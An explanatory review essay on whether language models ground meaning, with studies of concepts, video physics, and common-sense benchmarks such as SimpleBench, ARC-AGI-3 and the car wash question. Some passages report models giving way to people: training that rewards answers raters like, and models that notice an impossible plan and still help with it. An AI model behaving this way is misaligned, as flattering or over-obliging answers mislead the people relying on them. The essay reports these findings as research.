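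A language model also gets its words from that community, so its "Peano" may refer to Peano. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* counters that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. Luke has this intention, but whether a model does is disputed.

The reply answers Harnad well, but it doesn't show that models understand. Luke refers to Peano despite being wrong about him. If reference requires so little, a model can refer to things and still have little or no understanding.

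### Which kind of grounding?

Mollo and Millière think that much of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for five different things:

- Referential grounding connects an internal state to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other internal states, as in a dictionary.
- Communicative grounding is the common understanding that two speakers establish in a conversation.
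- Epistemic grounding connects what a system outputs to a reliable store of facts.

Harnad's problem is about reference, or how a system's internal states can be about things in the world. Mollo and Millière hold that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A robot with cameras could lack it, for example, if the robot's internal states had no stable connection to particular things. On their account, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system keeps the state because it carries this information. Post-training could meet the second condition. If raters prefer true answers about Paris, training strengthens the internal states that track facts about Paris because they help produce true answers, and whether those answers are true depends on the actual city.

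Schüle's *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite view of post-training, arguing that it controls a model's output without greatly changing its internal representations, and that earlier models handled word meanings in a similar way without it. That was a fair description of light adjustments to an assistant's manner. It fits reasoning models less well, because developers train them at length on problems with checked answers. But raters can also reward answers that merely sound true, and training then favours internal states that track the raters' opinions.

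A related dispute is about whether language models know anything. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) credited them with "instrumental knowledge", the kind used to perform tasks, and suggested that the models might also have some of people's knowledge of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) replied in *LLMs don't know anything* that a language model is a model of text that people can use, and objected to treating it as an agent that knows things. They also denied that a system could come to understand causes merely by learning to predict.

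The first objection is weaker for a model in a harness that lets it act, see the result and try something else. The second is partly an empirical question, and researchers have found structures in text-trained networks that mirror maps and game boards. Learning to predict text that describes experiments and their outcomes can also force a learner to track causes. But a system that has only read about interventions cannot choose one to resolve its own uncertainty, so Goddu and colleagues are right that training on prediction alone leaves something out.

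### Comparing concepts with people's

If bodily experience shapes concepts, models trained on text should differ from people most on words whose meaning involves the body. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,400 English words, and compared the results with two existing sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others concerned the senses, or how much people use their hands, mouth or legs when dealing with what the word refers to.

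The models matched people best on the non-sensory ratings, less well on the sensory ones and worst on those about movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings. Grounding theories predict this pattern, but the experiment compared finished models that differed in other ways too, so training on images may not explain all of the difference. The experiment also measured only answers to rating questions, and a model might give an odd number for how much "kick" involves the torso and still write correctly about kicking.

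Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, added brain recordings. A Mandarin speaker retold eight stories while a scanner measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Then 22 people listened to the recorded stories, an hour in total, in the same kind of scanner. Separately, 20 people rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, space, emotion, causality and animacy (how far a word relates to living things). Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words with the same instructions.

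The researchers used each set of ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to the words, then used that estimate to predict the listeners' brain activity, after allowing for the sound of the speech. Every model's ratings predicted this activity about as well as the human ratings did. Hong and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because two sets of ratings can predict equally well overall and still be organised differently. A statistical classifier could tell the human patterns from every model's.

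They then asked whether newer and larger models came closer to people on two measures. One was the correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings. The other was overlap in the brain data, measured as the share of what the human and model ratings explained together that the human ratings could explain on their own.

| Dimension | Do ratings get closer to people's? | Does overlap in the brain data grow? |
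|---|---|---|
| Emotion | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Animacy | No clear trend | Yes |
| Causality | Yes | No clear trend |
| Social content | Yes | Yes |
| Perception, movement, space, time, attention, drive | Yes | Yes |

Emotion also had the lowest overlap of the ten dimensions, and animacy was furthest from the human pattern on another measure, the layout of the dimensions in the brain data. Hong and colleagues conclude that models only partly capture concepts that depend on feelings, agency and social life, but their own trends for social content are more encouraging than that suggests. Perception and movement improved too, which is some evidence against the idea that lacking a body sets a fixed limit, though some of the later models were also trained on images.

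The study can't show that models will remain unable to grasp emotion. It used one speaker and five models, the newest from April 2025, and ordered the models by outside estimates of their size. With so few models, the lack of a clear trend is weak evidence that there is none. Each word also appeared without context, and "father" has a different emotional weight in a story about a funeral. Post-training, which teaches assistants an even tone, might also affect how they rate emotional words.

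### Pictures, video and robots

Many current systems learn from more than text. A model trained on captioned photographs gets some of the pairs the octopus lacked, such as the word "coconut" with a picture of one. Bender and Koller agreed that adding such data could make it possible to learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend.

Searle did not think giving a computer senses would help it understand. He wrote that if he sat inside a robot's head, some of the Chinese symbols might come from its camera and others might move its arms, but he would not know this. His argument again assumes that the robot understands only what the man inside it understands. The camera makes an obvious difference to Harnad's problem, because the symbols now depend on what is in front of the robot.

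Researchers can test whether video teaches a network how objects behave. One method comes from research on babies, who look longer at impossible events. Researchers show the network two nearly identical videos, for example one where a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out, and another where it vanishes. The network passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible video, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

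Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether V-JEPA, a network from Meta, had learned intuitive physics from video. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel. It scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, while networks that predicted pixels and multimodal language models that answered in words scored closer to chance. The researchers took this as evidence that a system can learn basic facts about objects by watching, without anyone building them in.

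A few months later, researchers at Meta released *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more varied and realistic scenes. People were nearly always right, but most of the models scored around 50%, which is no better than chance. A sceptic can say that the earlier success depended on simple scenes, and that a system that really knew that objects persist would know it in cluttered ones too. Supporters can reply that the networks of the time were small and had trouble keeping track of a scene for long enough, which is a problem of memory. Together, the two results fit an ability that is real but narrow.

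Video generators allow a different test. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids pouring, and gave the models the opening seconds to continue. A score of 100% meant that the result was as close to the real video as a second take of the same event. The best model scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most realistic videos but scored only about 10%, which shows that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Scores rose quickly, and in April 2025 the Chinese company Sand AI reported 56% for its model Magi-1. All these figures are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of how early video models failed than of what current ones can do.

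Action is a further kind of contact, because a robot can observe what happens when it pushes something. Meta's researchers trained a successor, V-JEPA 2 (2025), on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of video from robot arms. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. After so much internet video, a small amount of data about action was enough to make it useful for simple tasks. That fits the example of "left", where a little contact settles a lot, though these tasks are far easier than running a kitchen.

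### What grounding is needed for

The arguments become easier to judge if we ask what the contact is supposed to provide.

To refer to things in the world, a system probably needs very little direct contact with them. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a link through other speakers' past use of a word is enough, as it is for almost everyone who mentions Aristotle. On Searle's view, no amount of contact would be enough for a computer program. Neither view helps a user decide whether to believe what the system outputs about Aristotle.

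Accurate knowledge is a separate matter, and text can supply a lot of it. People who have been blind from birth know that ripe bananas are yellow and that orange is closer to red than to blue, because other people told them. Text lacks what people seldom write down, such as exactly how hard to grip an egg, and what has changed since it was written. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that movement is one of the areas that text covers less well. Images, video and search tools can fill some of these gaps.

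Language models can do a task well but explain it badly, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gave language models two technical jobs and checked whether their changes worked and whether their explanations matched the measurements. The first job was to tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The models could see little of what caused the results, and their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. The second job was to choose the settings for training a neural network, where the causes were easier to observe. In that job, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes worked. The combined gap of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, and the experiment covers only these two jobs.

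The explanations were equally coherent in both jobs, so no one could have told from them alone which changes would work. People can also do something well but explain it wrongly, as when a good cyclist gives a wrong account of how a bicycle stays up. But cyclists learned to ride by trying and falling, and a system that must act well in a new setting needs some equivalent way to learn from its mistakes, whether in training or on the job.

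## Have AI systems caught up with people on tests of common sense?

AI systems have caught up with people on the best-known tests of common sense, mostly during 2026. The leading models now score about as well as ordinary people on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, and the best of them learns the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person. These results need careful interpretation because the human scores come from fairly small groups, the software harness a model runs in can change its score by 30 points or more, and programs with very little common sense passed an earlier test of it.

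### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, which he then developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if you replace "big" with "small," it refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't settle the answer. The designers also avoided questions that a program could answer by checking which words usually appear together. They thought a machine would have to know how containers work to answer the trophy question.

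In a 2016 competition to work out what ambiguous pronouns referred to, the best program got 58% right, not far above chance. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar sentences were getting more than 90%, though they still failed at much ordinary reasoning. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and three co-authors accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had therefore acquired common sense. The test's designers had hoped that only a system with general knowledge of the world could resolve the pronouns, but this turned out to be wrong.

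### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions that most people get right and that the models of its day got wrong. The questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. Each has six options, so guessing scores about 17%. In one published example, someone adds ice cubes to a pan over several minutes while frying an egg in it, and the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, although the question includes numbers that make it look like an arithmetic problem. A model's score is its average accuracy over five attempts at every question, according to *SimpleBench*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

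The human baseline on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko. The introduction on the SimpleBench website still says every model scores below the human baseline, but the website Tabbit reports two later leaderboard scores above it, 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

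The human baseline of 83.7% is uncertain because it comes from only nine people, all native English speakers with at least high-school maths. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if all the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 79% to 89%. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both fall inside that range. So nobody can tell from these figures in which month models overtook people, but the 42-point gap of 2024 has clearly gone.

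The standard prompt also tells the model to pick "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint for a question about melting ice and one an ordinary user wouldn't give. SimpleBench was never a fair sample of everyday reasoning, because its designers looked for questions that would defeat the models of the time. It probably made models look worse than they were in 2024, but it may overstate their ability now that developers have had two years to work on questions of this type. Newer tests such as BrainBench and ActiveVision use other easy questions that strong models fail.

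### Working out a new rule

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system can learn something new, and require as little everyday knowledge as possible. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to let every loose block fall to the bottom.

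The puzzles rely only on core knowledge, a term from psychology for the basic expectations that people seem to have from very early in life. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, lists four kinds:

- Objects hold together, persist, and can collide or hide one another.
- Shapes have symmetries, and an inside and an outside.
- Things fall, gather momentum and bounce.
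- Some things act with a purpose.

ARC's designers exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". The puzzles test only a small part of common sense. They can't show, for example, whether a system knows that a polyester shirt makes a bad salad. But the expectations on the list underlie much of the rest of common sense, and the puzzles show whether a system can apply them in new situations.

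Language models did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years, with the best scores rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later four teams passed 85%, and the best, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, according to results the foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

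Some of this progress may come from practice. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to them. The test puzzles were secret, so the model can't have memorised their answers, but a system that has practised on a million similar puzzles has less to work out than a person who has never seen one.

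### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The foundation made 25 of them public as a demonstration and kept the other 110 for testing. The test games are harder and deliberately different. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so playing is much closer to the way people learn to ride a bicycle than a multiple-choice test is. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

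The scoring rewards economy. If a typical tested person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. A score of 100% means roughly that the system finished every level at least as economically as the typical person who finished it.

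Low scores are therefore ambiguous. A system would score about 8% if it finished every level in three and a half times as many moves as a person, but it could also score 8% by finishing a few levels efficiently and failing the rest.

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

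### How much of the failure came from the harness

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to memory. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of this record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products: one keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material before it is lost. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

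Newer models show the same effect. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on private games with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and made up a shorthand to track what was happening. The December figures in the table come from Faisal's report.

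| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best December score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

A person who forgot every thought between moves would also play badly, but that wouldn't mean they didn't understand objects or goals. So the 7.8% was poor evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol could learn a new game. The same problem applies to other early failures in long, interactive tasks where the harness discarded what the model had worked out. It matters much less for short questions like those in SimpleBench, which a model can answer in one go.

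But the harness is only part of the explanation. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the same games. Astra, released two months later, did far better with similar settings, so the models themselves also improved a great deal.

The opposite danger is that a harness can supply insights that came from the people who wrote it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a harness that researchers developed using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got existing Claude models to about 99% on the public games. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions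 with what has happened, and then plan inside the program. This shows that the models could carry out such a method once people had supplied it, which is a lesser achievement than devising it. The team also reran the low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply in which Chollet accepts general settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. This seems sensible, because people taking the test can use their working memory but get no advice from someone who has already played. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score.

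Good record-keeping can also help a much smaller system perform well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tests a guess about the rules with a short burst of moves, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can reread. It scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard without having its weights trained on the test games, although Frieder credits many design and training choices, not just the files.

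### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but an ordinary person solves far fewer of the tasks.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post, estimates that the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 is no more than about 53%. About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a puzzle if at least two of them solved it at least in part. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles that the foundation uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% around the end of 2025, so by this measure AI had roughly matched the average person, although the official leaderboard still showed it 47 points behind humans.

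The post suggests two reasons why people did so badly. Some puzzles may have several reasonable answers when the test accepts only one, and others may just be hard. If ambiguity were the main reason, no solver could score far above the human average except by luck. The 91.25% score in the 2026 competition suggests that difficulty matters more, although that competition used a different set of hidden puzzles.

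The results for ARC-AGI-3 are similar. The foundation paid 458 members of the public to try the games in San Francisco, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. Adding up its table gives 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end, and the foundation made these games easier than the private ones. Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness was therefore probably already better than an average person's score.

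These averages may understate what people can do. Participants in both studies had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, which gave them a reason to abandon hard puzzles for easier ones. People with more time and more motivation would presumably do better. The foundation can also reasonably reply that it wanted to show that the puzzles are within human reach, and two independent solvers are enough to show that. But saying that AI trails the average person is a different claim, and the leaderboard made the two easy to confuse.

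### Whether the scores predict anything else

People mostly care about a test score because they expect it to predict how a system will do on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked whether scores on four widely used common-sense tests do so. WinoGrande is a larger successor to the Winograd challenge. HellaSwag has models choose the likely continuation of an everyday scene, Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models on these tests and on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as following a character's false belief, noticing that a story is physically impossible, and recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

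Models that ranked high on the common-sense tests also tended to rank high on the false-belief and impossible-story tasks. On the other tasks the relationship was mostly weak or inconsistent, and it was sometimes reversed for working out what a speaker implies. On average, only about one of the top three models on a common-sense test was also in the top three on another task, and a model's rank differed by six places out of 23. The social test was not reliably the best predictor of rank on the social tasks, and the same was true of the physical test and the physical tasks.

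Rankings on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with rankings on the false-belief task, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of WinoGrande. The drop is surprising if both versions measure the same knowledge, because a person who knows why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase still knows it when the sentence is reworded.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether common-sense scores add anything to what you could predict from a model's size, its family and its results on grammar, maths and science questions. After they allowed for these, no correlation remained statistically significant, though they had too few models to rule out a link. But in a second analysis, they predicted the results of a whole family of models that they had left out of the calculation, and adding the common-sense scores clearly improved the predictions for false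 beliefs and impossible stories.

All 23 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, and some of the tasks had only a few dozen questions. The study also scored models by which answer they gave the highest probability, so none could reason before answering. Current reasoning models may well be more consistent from one task to the next. Still, the study is a good reason not to use a high SimpleBench score to predict how a model will handle a difficult customer.

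### What passing shows

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that general intelligence is the best explanation of what current models can do. People judge one another's intelligence in much the same way. Nobody can observe a student's intelligence directly, but if the student writes well, does mathematics and holds a sensible conversation, intelligence is a simpler explanation than a separate trick for each.

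Mitchell replies that a high score does not by itself show that a system has the ability the test is named for. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and says that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 1900s for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He was usually right, but only when the questioner knew the answer. A psychologist eventually found that he was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

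Mitchell's objection is strong against any single test. People who do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others, so a few results support a broad conclusion about a person. Gevers and Daelemans found this pattern only inconsistently in the models they studied. High scores on the Winograd challenge clearly did not show that models had the ability it was meant to test.

It is weaker against the results as a whole. An inference to the best explanation depends on how good the rival explanations are, and these have become less plausible. Word statistics could explain success with pronouns, but the private ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words and their solutions are not on the internet. Practice on similar games could still explain part of Astra's score. But a system that finishes nearly every unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the typical person must be able to work out new rules quickly,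 however it acquired that ability. The same models do well on everyday questions and research mathematics, so Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks have a good case that the ability is broad.

A system can have a broad ability and still work very differently from a person. Few people play a puzzle game by writing its rules in a private logical notation, but the score doesn't depend on the method. This affects how far a passing score can be trusted, because people choose test questions that seem to them to cover a subject, and those questions will tend to miss any gaps that no person would have. Mitchell suggests borrowing a method from psychologists who study babies and animals and can't ask their subjects what they are thinking. They change one detail of a task at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have begun to do this with ARC-style puzzles, for instance in ConceptARC,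 which groups them by the concept each requires.

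## Why do strong models fail questions that people find easy?

Strong models fail some easy questions because they don't make enough use of knowledge they have, and others because they interpret images poorly. Some of the questions are also harder for people than their designers assumed. The best-studied question is about washing a car, and researchers have tested it by changing one detail at a time, as Mitchell recommends.

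### The car wash question

Suppose you tell a chatbot that you want to wash your car and ask, "The car wash is 100 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In February 2026 a social media user put a version of this question to four chatbots, and all four recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tried it on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*.

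Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven openly available models leaned towards each answer. Their score is

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word as its final answer. A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. A score of +4.9, for example, means that "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car.

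If a model treated bringing the car as a requirement, the distance to the car wash would not affect its score. Such a model might score +8 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and −2 for one 10 kilometres away, but −5 for the car wash at both distances.

None of the seven models behaved like this. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for the coffee shop, and were lower by a roughly constant amount. Two of the models show the pattern:

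| | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average effect of needing the car | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Needing the car at the car wash lowered Qwen3-32B's score for walking, but by far too little to cancel the model's preference for walking short distances. It favoured driving to a car wash 2 kilometres away, but largely because 2 kilometres is a long walk. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, though its scores changed with distance in a similar way. It got the question right because it had so little preference for walking to begin with.

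The models had to answer without writing anything first, so the experiment shows what they tend to answer by default. A model that reasons before it answers may correct the mistake.

### When caution passes for common sense

Li and colleagues also worried that a model could answer "drive" just because it tends to pick the cautious option. You can walk to the car wash if you are only buying a gift card, so a model that still recommends driving has not understood why the car mattered.

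So they produced 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry but a lamp isn't. Human raters confirmed that each version had a clear answer. Ten models then answered the questions with their usual reasoning settings. The table shows how often some of them chose the option that accounts for the hidden requirement, such as driving.

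| | When the requirement applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if you test it only on questions with a hidden requirement, but when there was no such requirement, it allowed for one almost twice as often as people did. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the versions with a hidden requirement from those without one about as well as the human raters did. The human figures slightly overstate people's performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

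The models were weakest on questions like the original one, where an object has to be present. They chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### Stating the goal first

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) examines whether a model that recommends walking to the car wash lacks the knowledge that the car has to be there. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question with different instructions, 20 times each.

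| What the model received with the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

One of the facts was that the car was parked in the driveway, but the facts helped much less than the instruction did. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural way to continue. With only the role and the instruction, the model wrote down a task about the car in all 17 successes and a task about the person in the three failures.

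The instruction did not mention cars, so the model must already have known that the car needs to be there but not used that knowledge. Jo's follow-up test also fits this explanation. Jo replied to the 20 wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected 19 of them, though the follow-up was a heavy hint.

The remedy can fail inside a longer prompt. In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the same instruction produced 100 right answers out of 100 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Jo placed it inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview coach, the model got either none or six out of 20 right, depending on the user profile. That prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. One response began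 with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo also never asked a version in which walking was right, so a model that had just become more likely to recommend driving would have scored as well. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably helped the model tell apart the two versions of each paired question, by only four percentage points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its score about the same when a requirement applied. When the requirement was absent, the model took that into account about five percentage points more often. Jo's evidence that the knowledge was there still stands, but asking a model to state the goal doesn't fix the problem in general.

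### Other easy questions

One question can't show how widespread the problem is, so Tang (2026) wrote *BrainBench*, a set of 100 questions with five for each of 20 types of failure. Some involve an object that has to be present, such as a boat that needs to get to a repair dock. Others involve a broken device, a blocked view, sarcasm, or a false premise. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right. It answered only 74% of the questions correctly on every attempt, so some of its right answers were partly luck.

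Accuracy varied widely by question type. The models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, which people often misjudge, but only 40% on questions about objects that have to be present and about what someone can see from a given place. Extended thinking added about three points overall. Tang reports that it lowered accuracy on some types, including a 27-point drop for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics. The evidence for this is weak because, although Tang describes ten attempts per question, the total of 300 answers per model implies only three. With three attempts at each of the five everyday physics questions, a 27-point drop would be four answers out of 15.

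Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test any people, and some of the intended answers are debatable. One question is whether to google the fix or call your provider when your internet connection is down. Tang's answer is to call, but many people would google it on their phone.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to what they call salience bias, in which prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate when it should check whether the plan can work. They assembled 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include many figures to calculate with. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models with 54.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below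 30%. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a model had failed and rewrote those it passed. The failed responses are more informative. Many mentioned the problem and then went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of all questions. So some of these failures are closer to being too obliging than to being ignorant.

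Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact directly, without the task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. However, these questions covered only cases where the original response had already mentioned the problem, so a high success rate was expected. The result doesn't show how much the models know in cases where they missed the problem completely. An instruction to check first whether the task is possible also raised the scores of two models, but every task in the test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would also do well.

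### Missing understanding or poor sight?

Models have even more trouble with some questions about pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 realistic pictures with tasks such as following one rope through a tangle, counting closed loops, or finding the shapes that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%.

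Most of the evidence suggests that this failure comes from poor sight rather than poor understanding. People do these tasks by looking back and forth between parts of the picture. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested convert the picture into a fixed series of tokens at the start, and reasoning can't recover details lost in this step. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum cost nearly a hundred times as much per picture, but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. With no reasoning, it scored 2.4% whether or not it received the picture. In path-following tasks, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two.

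The models did much better when they could write and run programs to analyse the pictures, and Fable 5's score rose to 50.6%. Writing a program that finds matching shapes requires some grasp of what counts as a match, so something else must have caused many of its earlier failures. The programs often failed on shadows and rough textures, and the models then accepted results that a glance at the picture would have ruled out, as you would expect if they see badly. None of the three models that used programs got any of the tangled loops right.

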